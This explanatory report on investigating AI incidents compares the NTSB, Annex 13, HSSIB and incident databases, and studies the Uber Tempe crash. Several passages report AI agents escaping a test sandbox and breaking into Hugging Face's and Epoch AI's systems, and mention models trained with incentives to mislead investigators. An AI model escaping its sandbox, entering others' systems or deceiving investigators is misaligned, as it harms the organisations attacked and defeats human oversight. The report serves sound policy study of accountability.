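- Major shipping accidents have separate rules because the Coast Guard also investigates them. In 2000 Congress gave the two agencies a year to revise their written agreement and clarify when the NTSB leads, according to a note to the statute on govinfo. Even two agencies with decades of practice needed Congress to tell them to settle the question.

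The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. After the Washington collision, it recommended that the FAA require a collision-warning technology called ADS-B In. In February 2026, the board's members wrote to leaders in Congress to complain that the ALERT Act, a bill responding to the crash, would leave out that recommendation and many others (NTSB, 2026). The board has some ways to apply pressure. Each year it must give Congress a list of the recommendations that the transportation secretary did not act on acceptably, with any explanation the secretary gave.

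### The international rule for air accidents

Aviation also has a rule for accidents that involve several countries, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which is the treaty that set up the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The investigating authority must be independent, and its work must be separate from any court case.

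Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft accident happens normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. The lead country sends the others a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish its final report within a year if possible. Witness statements and cockpit recordings are kept out of other proceedings unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosing them outweighs the harm it may do to future investigations. Countries can opt out of parts of the annex by notifying the International Civil Aviation Organization, so practice varies.

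A similar rule for AI would have given Australia the lead in the Medicare case, with an American investigator taking part. The rule would be less clear in other cases. A plane usually crashes in one place, but an agent can run on servers in one country, attack a company in a second and expose data about people in a third.

### Copies of the model in newer fields

Other fields have borrowed parts of this design.

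| Body | Who controls it | Can it compel evidence? | How does it treat blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, United States | Independent agency | Yes | Names a probable cause, but courts cannot use its reports in damages suits |
| HSSIB, England | Independent public body | Yes | Does not assess blame or liability, and keeps most of its evidence confidential |
| Automated-vehicle inspectors, Britain | The transport secretary appoints them | Yes | Do not establish blame or liability |
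| Cyber Safety Review Board, United States | Department of Homeland Security | No | Had no power to punish, but criticised companies by name |

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) looks for risks to patients across England's health service. Its predecessor started work in 2017 without legal powers of its own. Since October 2023 HSSIB has been able to enter premises and demand documents and interviews. In return, the law makes it an offence to disclose most of what HSSIB collects, and anyone who wants that material for another purpose generally needs an order from the High Court. Organisations must respond to HSSIB's recommendations but can reject them.

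HSSIB's independence may not last. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. Dash reasonably wanted to simplify a crowded field of safety bodies, but nurses might be less open with an investigator whose colleagues can prosecute their hospital.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to creating a no-blame investigator for AI. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles in order to understand and reduce the risks. They can enter premises, demand information and seize evidence. But the transport secretary both appoints them and authorises the vehicles, so their independence depends partly on how the department treats them. The government has been aiming to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, and the inspectors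 have no track record yet.

The American government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to learn from major hacks. Its members were federal officials and experts from private companies, some of which competed with the companies the board reviewed. The board had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies' cooperation.

It still produced one impressive inquiry. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the emails of senior American officials. The board concluded in 2024 that a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft had let them in. Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers got the key, later realised it had no evidence for that theory, and corrected the statement only after the board had asked repeatedly. An outsider without legal powers can find out a lot, at least when the company cooperates and the government is an important customer.

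The board was politically vulnerable because it existed under a presidential order rather than a law. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone networks. By contrast, Congress would have had to vote to abolish the NTSB.

### Proposals for an AI board

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was an early proposal for an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety rules. Companies, workers and the public would all be able to report incidents, because voluntary reporting in American health care had missed many cases. Dixon and Frase also wanted a law requiring companies to build AI systems that an investigator could examine after an incident.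 They left it to others to define a "significant" incident and work out the details.

The Hugging Face breach made the idea more concrete. Within days, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed what the public still needed to know. Some questions were about the agents, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape. Others were about OpenAI, including whether it had seen similar incidents before and how it planned to restart testing. The questions about OpenAI turned out to be good ones, since it had seen warnings and had restarted its tests.

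In September the pair, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, it could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, investigations would open only after clear triggers and cover only the incident, the law would shield some confidential information, and a single agency would have priority so that companies did not face several similar inquiries.

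Choosing the triggers will be difficult. In their July article, Arnold and Llerena complain that state reporting laws depend on facts, such as whether a model deceived its developer, that only an investigation can establish. A board's triggers could have the same flaw. Events that people can see early, such as an agent entering another organisation's systems without permission, would be easier to use.

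GovAI's September brief, by Zaheed Kara, is less about creating a new body and more about what any investigator would need. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
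5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which reduce or remove penalties for companies that report early and honestly.
7. Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach without knowing that the intruder came from OpenAI. The seventh would have somebody check the repairs, which goes further than the NTSB's powers. The third might not require a public board, since a law could instead let companies hire approved outside investigators. That would be quicker to set up, but the investigators would again depend on the companies for work.

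The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, prefers a narrower duty to report, arguing that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and other minor events. The volume of reports is a fair concern, but under a voluntary system the company would decide which near misses anyone else hears about. A compromise might be to require reports only of near misses that crossed a clear line, such as an agent leaving its sandbox.

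A framework proposed in Utah is a much lighter version, with the NTSB's openness but not its powers. StateScoop reports that companies in the state's AI sandbox, a supervised programme for trying out products, would pledge to publish the findings of investigations, as the NTSB does.

### Who would do the work?

An AI board would compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. The NTSB already finds this hard, and its plan for its own use of AI lists specialised staffing and computing resources among the barriers (NTSB, 2025).

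The NTSB's statute suggests a partial answer, because it lets the board hire experts temporarily and gives those who conduct air accident investigations the same authority as the board itself. Under a similar law for AI, METR's researchers could have come to OpenAI with legal powers instead of an agreement whose terms OpenAI set. An AI board would also need fewer people than a regulator, because it could choose a handful of cases a year. Congress has authorised $154 million for the NTSB's work on planes, trains, ships, roads and pipelines in 2028. But hiring METR's staff would not make METR larger or less dependent on AI companies for its other work.

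### Secrets, and dependence on the company

Companies worry that an investigator will reveal how their models work. Dixon and Frase warn of pushback from companies unless the government addresses this concern. The NTSB already handles trade secrets, and it can publish them if health and safety require it, normally after giving the company a chance to object. The board makes the final decision, whereas in the Hugging Face inquiry OpenAI decided how many passages of its agents' reasoning the public could read.

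AI adds a danger that trade-secret law was not written for. A detailed account of how an agent escaped might help someone else's agent escape, so a board would sometimes have to keep its best evidence secret. Arnold and Llerena accept that risk but point out that outside experts, many of them posting on social media, were invaluable in understanding the breach.

Dependence on the company is harder to avoid. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access", and Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of that investigation "terrifying". A subpoena would have removed some of those limits. With one, an independent board could have asked to see the May message board and to speak to the managers who knew about it, regardless of the dates OpenAI preferred.

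But a subpoena can't make a company helpful. The NTSB can take wreckage to a hangar, but a large model may run only on its developer's computers, using software few outsiders understand. Wijk and colleagues misread a key word in the agents' messages until their third visit, and a hostile company might have let them continue. The party system gives companies a reason to cooperate, because those inside the investigation see the evidence early and can correct mistakes about their products. This incentive probably works better for a manufacturer that expects to deal with the board for decades than for a start-up that may not exist next year.

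### Models that change before the inquiry ends

If the NTSB takes more than two years to finish a report, it has to explain the delay to Congress. In that time, an AI developer may replace a model several times, so a finding about the original model's training might not apply to any model still in use.

Dixon and Frase suggest an equivalent of a flight recorder, which would save a "snapshot" of the model's technical data during an incident. GovAI's recommendation on preserving data has a similar aim. But to reproduce what happened, investigators would need the instructions, tools and test environment as well as the saved model. In the Hugging Face case, they would also need the messages from more than a thousand other agents.

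A board could also report in stages, as Annex 13 requires. A preliminary report after 30 days could warn other companies about a flaw while they still use similar models, and the final report could focus on longer-lasting causes. OpenAI stopped training its research model within a week of finding the agents on its network, but the way its teams pass on warnings might have stayed the same for years.

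### When prosecutors come first

By November, the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and the attorneys general of several states were investigating the Hugging Face breach, according to *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). In August, state attorneys general (2026) had told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Staff who expect to be witnesses in those cases have good reason to say little to anyone, including a board that cannot punish them.

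Some critics think the threat of punishment should be stronger. A commentary on Tech Policy Press in August called for making AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an inquiry focused on how the model behaved, rather than on what managers decided, may help the company defend itself. That is a fair criticism of METR's narrow remit, but a no-blame inquiry can also examine managers' decisions. The NTSB examined the FAA's decisions after the Washington collision and published its findings. The arrangement does disadvantage victims, who cannot use the board's conclusions in court.

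The NTSB's exception for intentional crimes would cause particular trouble with AI. A break-in by an AI agent looks like a crime to the victim, and Hugging Face went to the FBI before anybody knew that the intruder was an agent from OpenAI's tests. Under the NTSB's rule, the attorney general could have immediately given the lead to the FBI, which would have started by looking for a human hacker. Congress could instead give an AI board priority as soon as the evidence points to an AI agent that nobody told to attack, and leave the FBI in charge when a person gave the order. The board would still have no priority over state investigations.

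## The case for public incident databases

A board that investigates a handful of cases a year can learn a lot about each one, but the lessons help only the people who hear about them. The same is true of investigations by companies and regulators. Supporters of public incident databases want the findings to go into a record that everyone can search.

They also argue that some causes become visible only when somebody compares cases. On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, reportedly because it failed to detect the glass. Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco, also hit a bus shelter in the city. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists both crashes among the AI Incident Database's new records. Each company might have attributed its own crash to bad luck. Anyone who sees the two records together can ask whether delivery robots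 have trouble with glass, and a third company can test its robots for the problem before they crash.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national database in the United States, makes a similar point in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). She argues that companies could look for the root cause if they saw several related incidents. Sidhu and colleagues, drawing on *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), argue that some harms look trivial in any one report and turn out to be serious only when somebody adds the reports up. Wei and Heim mention other users of such records, including insurers who need to estimate risks.

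### How the existing collections work

Three collections try to cover AI incidents of every kind: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Record numbers up to 1828 in November 2026 | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in December 2026 | More than 1,100 entries in July 2023 |
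| Source of records | Public submissions and editors' research, mostly news reports | News articles that software collects | Public submissions and contributors' research, mostly news reports |
| What qualifies | A specific event in which AI played a part in alleged harm or near harm | An event in which AI led to harm, or plausibly could | A public event that caused or could cause harm, or a controversy |
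| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | Human editors |
| Coding scheme | Several, none covering every record | Harm type, severity, industry and people affected, among others | Harm inside or outside the responsible organisation |

The AI Incident Database distinguishes reports, which are sources such as news articles or court filings, from incidents, which are the editors' short accounts of single events. Editors can attach many reports to one incident. In September 2023 the database had 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, according to Dixon and Frase. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out general criticism, routine outages and model errors that stayed inside a test. The attempt by Trajectory Labs agents to break into Epoch AI's live website did qualify, and is listed as number 1828 on the database's front page.

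The AI Incident Database's coding schemes record different aspects of an incident. One, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the harm, and two people code each incident independently, according to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. Another covers the system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of the failure, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". A scheme from MIT records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. Software assigned the MIT labels, according to the database.

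The OECD's collection is larger because software compiles nearly all of it. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on about a thousand AI-related events. Language models sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, then write a title, a summary and labels from the top three articles on each. The document gives two figures for the number of entries this produces each day, ten and thirty.

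An entry in a public incident database can be a warning or a piece of advice. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed nine entries for 2 December 2026. Six were hazards, and five of those were warnings or advice from public figures and agencies. One was Elon Musk's view that AI could wipe out humanity. Another was a British minister's advice to keep two bank accounts, after an AI-assisted attack had disrupted welfare and pension services. The software classed this entry as a hazard because the article was mainly about the advice.

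The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage may become a separate entry. That seems to be why Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which dates from 2025, appears under 2 December 2026. The monitor's 19,565 entries are therefore closer to a count of news stories than of events.

AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. Its coding still partly reflects that origin, because it separates damage to the responsible organisation's business from harm to users, society and the environment. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) uses AIAAIC's privacy and ethics cases to classify types of incident and the factors that contribute to them at each stage of a system's life.

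### What a record can tell about causes

Incident 37 in the AI Incident Database concerns an experimental tool that Amazon reportedly developed between 2014 and 2017 to score job applicants. According to the database's *Enterprise AI systems*, the tool, which had learned from a decade of résumés largely from men, allegedly showed gender bias.

The imbalance in the training data answers the first "why", and any company building a hiring tool can check its own data for the same problem. But it doesn't explain who at Amazon chose the résumés, whether anyone tested the tool for bias before recruiters saw its scores, or why the project continued if somebody raised the problem early. Those answers are probably in emails and meeting notes that journalists rarely get to see. The record has 34 reports attached to it, but news outlets often repeat one another's stories, so there may be far fewer independent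 sources.

Some entries lack even an initial explanation of the cause. On 9 November 2026, an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was injured. In a notice that the database reproduces, the city said the cause was unknown and promised to announce it later. The database's editors can add the findings when they are published, but nobody is required to send them.

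A database that relies on the news can therefore show people what to investigate, but it can seldom replace the investigation.

### Why the records don't combine

If each collection holds part of the picture, merging them might seem the obvious solution. Sidhu and colleagues explain why that is hard.

The collections use different definitions. On 1 December 2026 the OECD's monitor logged AI-driven cyberattacks on two Greek ministries. Security staff had stopped the attacks before they did any harm. The OECD calls that a hazard. The AI Incident Database would probably call it an incident, because people outside the AI system prevented the harm. Under the EU AI Act it would not be a serious incident, since none of the listed harms occurred. Anyone combining the three sources would have to decide anew whether to count each case.

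Nobody has settled how to count repeated failures either. In the AI Incident Database, Discord's moderation software wrongly banning more than 8,000 users counts as one incident, while two robots hitting bus shelters in Chicago count as two. Both choices are reasonable, but the total is a poor measure of how much harm occurred. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, along with how to decide when an incident begins and ends. In the European Commission's draft template, for example, the "end date" could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

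Details about the cause are the hardest to combine, because the Commission's template and the OECD's reporting framework collect them at different stages. A database that copied only first reports would put early guesses from the Commission's template next to more detailed answers from the OECD's framework. Early answers can also be wrong, so two first reports may agree only because two people made the same guess.

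Sidhu and colleagues consider having several coding schemes less of a problem, because one can describe the harm and another the cause. But schemes go out of date. Most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of AI methods that predates the current generation of language models.

### Three reports of one fault

The model update that made an AI system ignore the decimal comma shows what a shared record would need. Suppose the clinic, the bank and the tax office each bought a different product built on that model and reported the error to a different regulator.

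| Field | Medical regulator | Financial regulator | Data protection authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Medication error | Wrongful credit refusal | Inaccurate personal data |
| Harm | Overdose | Lost loan | Excessive tax bill |
| Product | Prescription reader | Loan application reader | Tax return scanner |
| Suspected cause | Nurse did not check the dose | Poor scan | Unknown |
| Date noticed | 6 March | 20 April | 11 June |
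| First wrong reading | 4 March | 5 March | 3 March |
| What the system did | Read 2,5 mg as 25 | Read €412,50 as €41250 | Read €980,40 as €98040 |
| Underlying model | Model A, 3 March version | Model A, 3 March version | Model A, 3 March version |

The last three rows show that all three products use the same version of the same model, that the errors began within three days of its release, and that each number was exactly ten or a hundred times too large. A search by label, harm, product or suspected cause would miss this connection, and people noticed the errors months apart.

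A popular model's name might appear in thousands of reports, so the version and the first wrong reading are needed to narrow the search. The plain description of the error points to the comma, but an engineer would still have to test the model to confirm it.

Sidhu and colleagues' proposed reporting template includes all three of these fields. The reporter must give the model's name and version, list the start date and detection date separately, and describe what the system did without trying to explain it. The reporter also marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. The Commission's draft template instead identifies the product by its EU database number, serial or batch number and software version. In this example, those identifiers could give three different answers and hide the match.

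But the clinic may not know which model its prescription reader uses. Booth (2026) reports in *TIME* that more than a third of incidents since 2023 in the AI Incident Database involve an unknown AI developer. Atherton, one of the database's editors, explains in the article that news stories about scams tend to name the platform where the scam spread but not the tool that made it. Shared fields would therefore work only if suppliers had to tell customers which model version their products use.

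The existing databases would probably miss this match even if all three errors made the news. The OECD's software groups events with similar summaries, and a summary of an overdose wouldn't much resemble one of a tax bill. The AI Incident Database links repeats of the same failure as "variants", but only if the harms are similar too. An editor who spotted the connection could still mark the three as related.

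### Proposals for a better record

In 2024, Dixon and Frase proposed creating a safety board and legally requiring companies to report certain incidents. Voluntary reports from organisations, professionals and the public would fill the gaps. One central set of minimum requirements would keep the records comparable, and each agency could adapt it to its own field. Dixon and Frase found only two organisations that were then actively collecting reports of all kinds of AI incidents, and both relied on public submissions.

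In a 2025 follow-up, summarised by Sidhu and colleagues, CSET recommended that reports cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. The technical data would include developers' documentation of their models, so it could well have exposed the link between the clinic and the bank. CSET would require companies to report every incident, however minor, as well as near misses.

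The OECD's common reporting framework, also from 2025, has 29 criteria. Reporters can attribute the failure to the data, the model or the system, and can select human error, deliberate misuse or overreliance on the AI. Other criteria cover how independently the system acted and whether several systems interacted. The OECD says countries can share this format and still respond according to their own policies and laws. It is developing a way to submit reports in this format to its monitor, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Those additions could matter more than extra news articles, because a court or regulator has usually examined evidence that a journalist could not get.

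India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 also recommend a national incident database, and would keep reporting separate from penalties.

A more recent proposal concerns incidents that developers never see. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) summarises a memo responding to New York's RAISE Act, which applies to the developers of frontier models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer cannot observe it. In June 2026 University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer might have nothing to report.

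Matias and Zhang want reporting along the whole supply chain, including by the organisations that deploy agents. They would judge an agent's risk by its autonomy, tools and setting instead of by the computing power used to train it. They also want to make reporting less burdensome and to set standards for reports, their analysis and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. The hardest problem they raise is that some training gives models an incentive to mislead investigators, which researchers have no reliable way to prevent. Better report forms would not help if the logs used to complete them were false.

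### What the numbers can't show

Critics most often object that the existing databases reflect what journalists cover. Atherton and McGregor agree, and expect the databases to overrepresent wealthy countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and English-language news, and to underrepresent harms inside private organisations.

The editors' interests also affect what the database includes. Of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, at least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of fake election videos prompted him to look through older local coverage. His search preserved cases the international press had ignored, but the resulting count doesn't show that Kosovo has an unusual amount of AI harm.

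The same batch contains 27 records of scams and 25 of political influence operations, compared with 11 involving agents and cybersecurity. In many of the scams and influence operations, the AI did what its user wanted, so these records may be more useful to the police or a platform than to an engineer looking for the cause of a malfunction.

Many claims in the databases are unverified. The OECD does not check the accuracy of the articles its monitor uses. The AI Incident Database signals doubt with words such as "reportedly" in its titles, and its editors may reclassify or remove a record if later evidence undermines it. A separate field showing whether a claim is an allegation, an admission or an official finding would help researchers exclude the weakest cases.

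Even perfect records would not show whether AI is getting safer, because that requires dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use. If incidents double while use triples, the rate falls by a third. Aviation has both figures, and according to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Nobody publishes an equivalent of passenger miles for AI as a whole. Sean McGregor, who launched the database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for the harm the worst one does.

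Without usage figures, headlines about rising incidents are hard to interpret. Booth reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. The OECD tries to correct for growth by dividing incidents by all AI-related events in the news, and in one presentation it found that this share was stable even as the total rose. That is better than a raw count, but it measures how journalists divide their attention, so a wave of stories about AI companies' share prices would lower the share and make AI look safer.

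None of this affects the comma example, which required only three reports with the right details, not a rate or a representative sample. The databases are weakest as a source of statistics and much more useful for finding similar cases.

### What companies would rather keep private

The details that make a record useful are often the ones companies least want to publish. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) ask in *Message Incoming* whether a lab that found a dangerous flaw in its model would tell the world, notify the government in confidence or quietly fix it. They propose a voluntary national hub where companies and whistleblowers could report such flaws. The Frontier Model Forum already runs secure channels for its members to share information about weaknesses and threats, separately from any mandatory reporting. Members can use these channels to share details that would be dangerous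 to publish, but this doesn't help a clinic or bank that isn't a member.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that broad disclosure rules can burden companies while producing little useful information. He would limit reporting to critical incidents involving specific capabilities, and warned that reports could lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie replied that taking part would help a company show in court that it had acted reasonably. That seems more likely for a company that fixed the fault it reported than for one that reported the same fault three times.

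A database could also have two levels, with a short public record and a confidential file that only regulators and approved investigators can open. The confidential file would hold the logs, the users' conversations and any details that could help an attacker. The public record could include the model version, the date of the first error and a plain description of what the system did. This information is enough to connect the overdose to the tax bill without revealing the patient's name or how the model works.

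## Does the choice of investigator change the cause that is found?

If a company and a regulator would record different causes for the same failure, the choice of investigator affects which repairs are made and what people later find in the incident records. Safety researchers sum up the suspicion that investigators do differ in this way as "what you look for is what you find".

### Manuals and hospitals

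In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel compared eight accident investigation manuals. They looked at each manual's assumptions about how accidents happen, the kinds of factor it covers and the steps it sets out.

All eight manuals relied on what the researchers call complex linear models. In these models, an accident can have many causes, including weaknesses that nobody noticed for years, but the causes still lead to it in a chain. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. The researchers concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model, and that each cause then tends to become a specific problem to fix. A cause that the model leaves out will probably stay unfixed.

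Investigators may not realise that they are using a model. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, has published a warning that these models are rarely visible, even though they provide the reasoning behind the methods.

This is only indirect evidence that the choice of investigator matters, because the researchers compared manuals rather than teams investigating the same accident. All eight manuals shared one type of model, so investigators from different organisations who followed them might well overlook the same things.

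*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a routine cataract operation in which a patient received the wrong lens. The hospital's investigators found that the surgeon had brought the right lens into the operating room, an assistant had brought the wrong one, and the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a new protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, and added training, better paperwork and a poster. A year later another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, which this time the surgeon had chosen.

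Peerally and colleagues list eight problems with root-cause analysis in health care, several of which concern who investigates. Hospital staff usually investigate their own hospital, under a deadline of 60 days in Britain or 45 in the United States, whereas other high-risk industries use trained accident investigators. The staff also have to keep working with the people they question. They may therefore stop at a "cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out anything the hospital can't or won't change. If a supplier's badly designed equipment contributed, the hospital may still take responsibility for the repair, because it has no authority over the supplier. A clinic that buys an AI system has similarly little authority over the developer of the underlying model.

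The other problems would arise whoever investigated. The name "root cause" suggests that there is only one cause. Teams study each incident alone, choose weak remedies such as reminders, and tell staff little about the results. Hospitals also promise not to blame anyone, but disciplinary and legal processes continue as before.

Peerally and colleagues draw on a large body of research, but they don't compare a hospital team with an outside team on the same incident, so the lens case can't show that outsiders would have done better. An accident that several bodies investigated is more useful for that comparison.

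### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

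The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction | Drove on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere | Drove on |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere | Drove on |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane | Drove on |
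| 3.8 to 2.7 | Sometimes a vehicle, sometimes unknown | Sometimes nowhere, sometimes along the next lane | Drove on |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere | Drove on |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back its brakes |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Still in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
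| 0.02 | | | Vasquez took the wheel at 39 mph |

The car detected Herzberg early enough, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the information that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Uber's engineers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

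The delay at 1.2 seconds was deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited a second for the danger to pass or the operator to react. It gave the operator no warning during that second. After that, it could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision, not merely reduce its severity. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

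Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television programme for the whole trip.

### What each investigator concluded

| Investigator | Main question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe police | Could an attentive driver have avoided the crash? | Yes |
| County prosecutors | Did anyone commit a crime? | No case against Uber; a charge against Vasquez |
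| NTSB | What caused the crash, and what would prevent another? | Vasquez's distraction, with contributions from Uber, Arizona and Herzberg |
| Uber | What should change before testing resumes? | The software, the supervision of operators and the organisation |

The police concentrated on the driver. Four days after the crash, an officer of about Herzberg's height stood on the road at night in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, while a colleague drove the same car slowly towards the spot. The colleague could see the officer from 637 feet away. The police also tested the brakes and obtained records from the streaming companies. In June 2018 they concluded that the crash was avoidable.

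The local prosecutor, the Maricopa County Attorney, had a conflict of interest because his office had worked with Uber, as Phoenix New Times reported. He passed the case to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor in neighbouring Yavapai County. In her decision letter, Polk (2019) wrote that her office had agreed to review the case "for a charging decision only". She found no basis for criminal liability for Uber but wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further, according to Shepardson and Somerville's (2019) *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*. In 2020 a grand jury in Maricopa County indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

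The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (November 2019) agrees with the police about Vasquez. It names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

But the board also asked why she had stopped watching and why nothing else made up for it. Part of its answer was automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Their few checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, so Uber had reason to know about the problem. The company had no safety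 department, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager with no experience in the role.

The NTSB traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture at Uber and listed them as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight, because the state let companies test such cars without a state-approved safety plan. Another listed factor was Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

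Uber conducted an internal review and commissioned an outside one. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had created a separate safety department, put a second operator back in each car, and installed cameras that alert supervisors when an operator looks away. The software now kept a record of an object's earlier positions and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber admitted that it had underestimated how hard the operators' job was, according to Streetsblog USA.

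After the crash, the city of Tempe made another repair, replacing brick paving on the central strip beside the crash site with rocks and adding more signs. The paving had looked like a footpath, although signs nearby told pedestrians not to cross. The NTSB described the paving but didn't include it among the causes. Streetsblog USA, which covers street design, drew attention to the 45 mph speed limit and the distance to the nearest crosswalk.

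If Herzberg's family had sued, a court might have given its view of the cause, but Uber settled with them soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019).

### Where the accounts differ

These findings don't contradict one another. The police and the NTSB agreed that Vasquez wasn't watching the road and could have prevented the crash if she had been. The investigators differed mainly in how far they looked beyond her, and most stopped near something they had the power to change. Rasmussen's idea of a stopping rule predicts this fairly well. A prosecutor can charge a driver, a city can dig up a path, and a safety board can recommend that a state rewrite its rules.

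Uber's review fits less well. To protect itself, Uber could have blamed Vasquez, who had broken a clear rule, and perhaps fixed the software. Instead it made many of the organisational changes that the NTSB would have wanted, which is evidence that companies don't always stop at a convenient cause. But this doesn't show what Uber would have done alone, because the NTSB's investigators were telling it about the problems they found while it was making the changes. Uber also had a strong reason to show that it had reformed, because Arizona had suspended its testing. It had planned some of the technical and operational changes before the crash.

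Taking part in the NTSB's inquiry doesn't seem to have protected Uber or Arizona from criticism. The board criticised both, even though a senior manager from Uber's self-driving unit and one from Volvo sat in the group that analysed the automation, and Arizona's transport department was a party to the investigation.

The NTSB relied on Volvo and Uber for some of its evidence about what might have prevented the crash. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its own emergency braking would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber ran its newer software on the data from the crash and reported that this software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Each company's simulation made its own product look good. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the NTSB also cited outside track tests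 that broadly supported Volvo's results. It cited no such test of Uber's newer software.

### Macrae's second look

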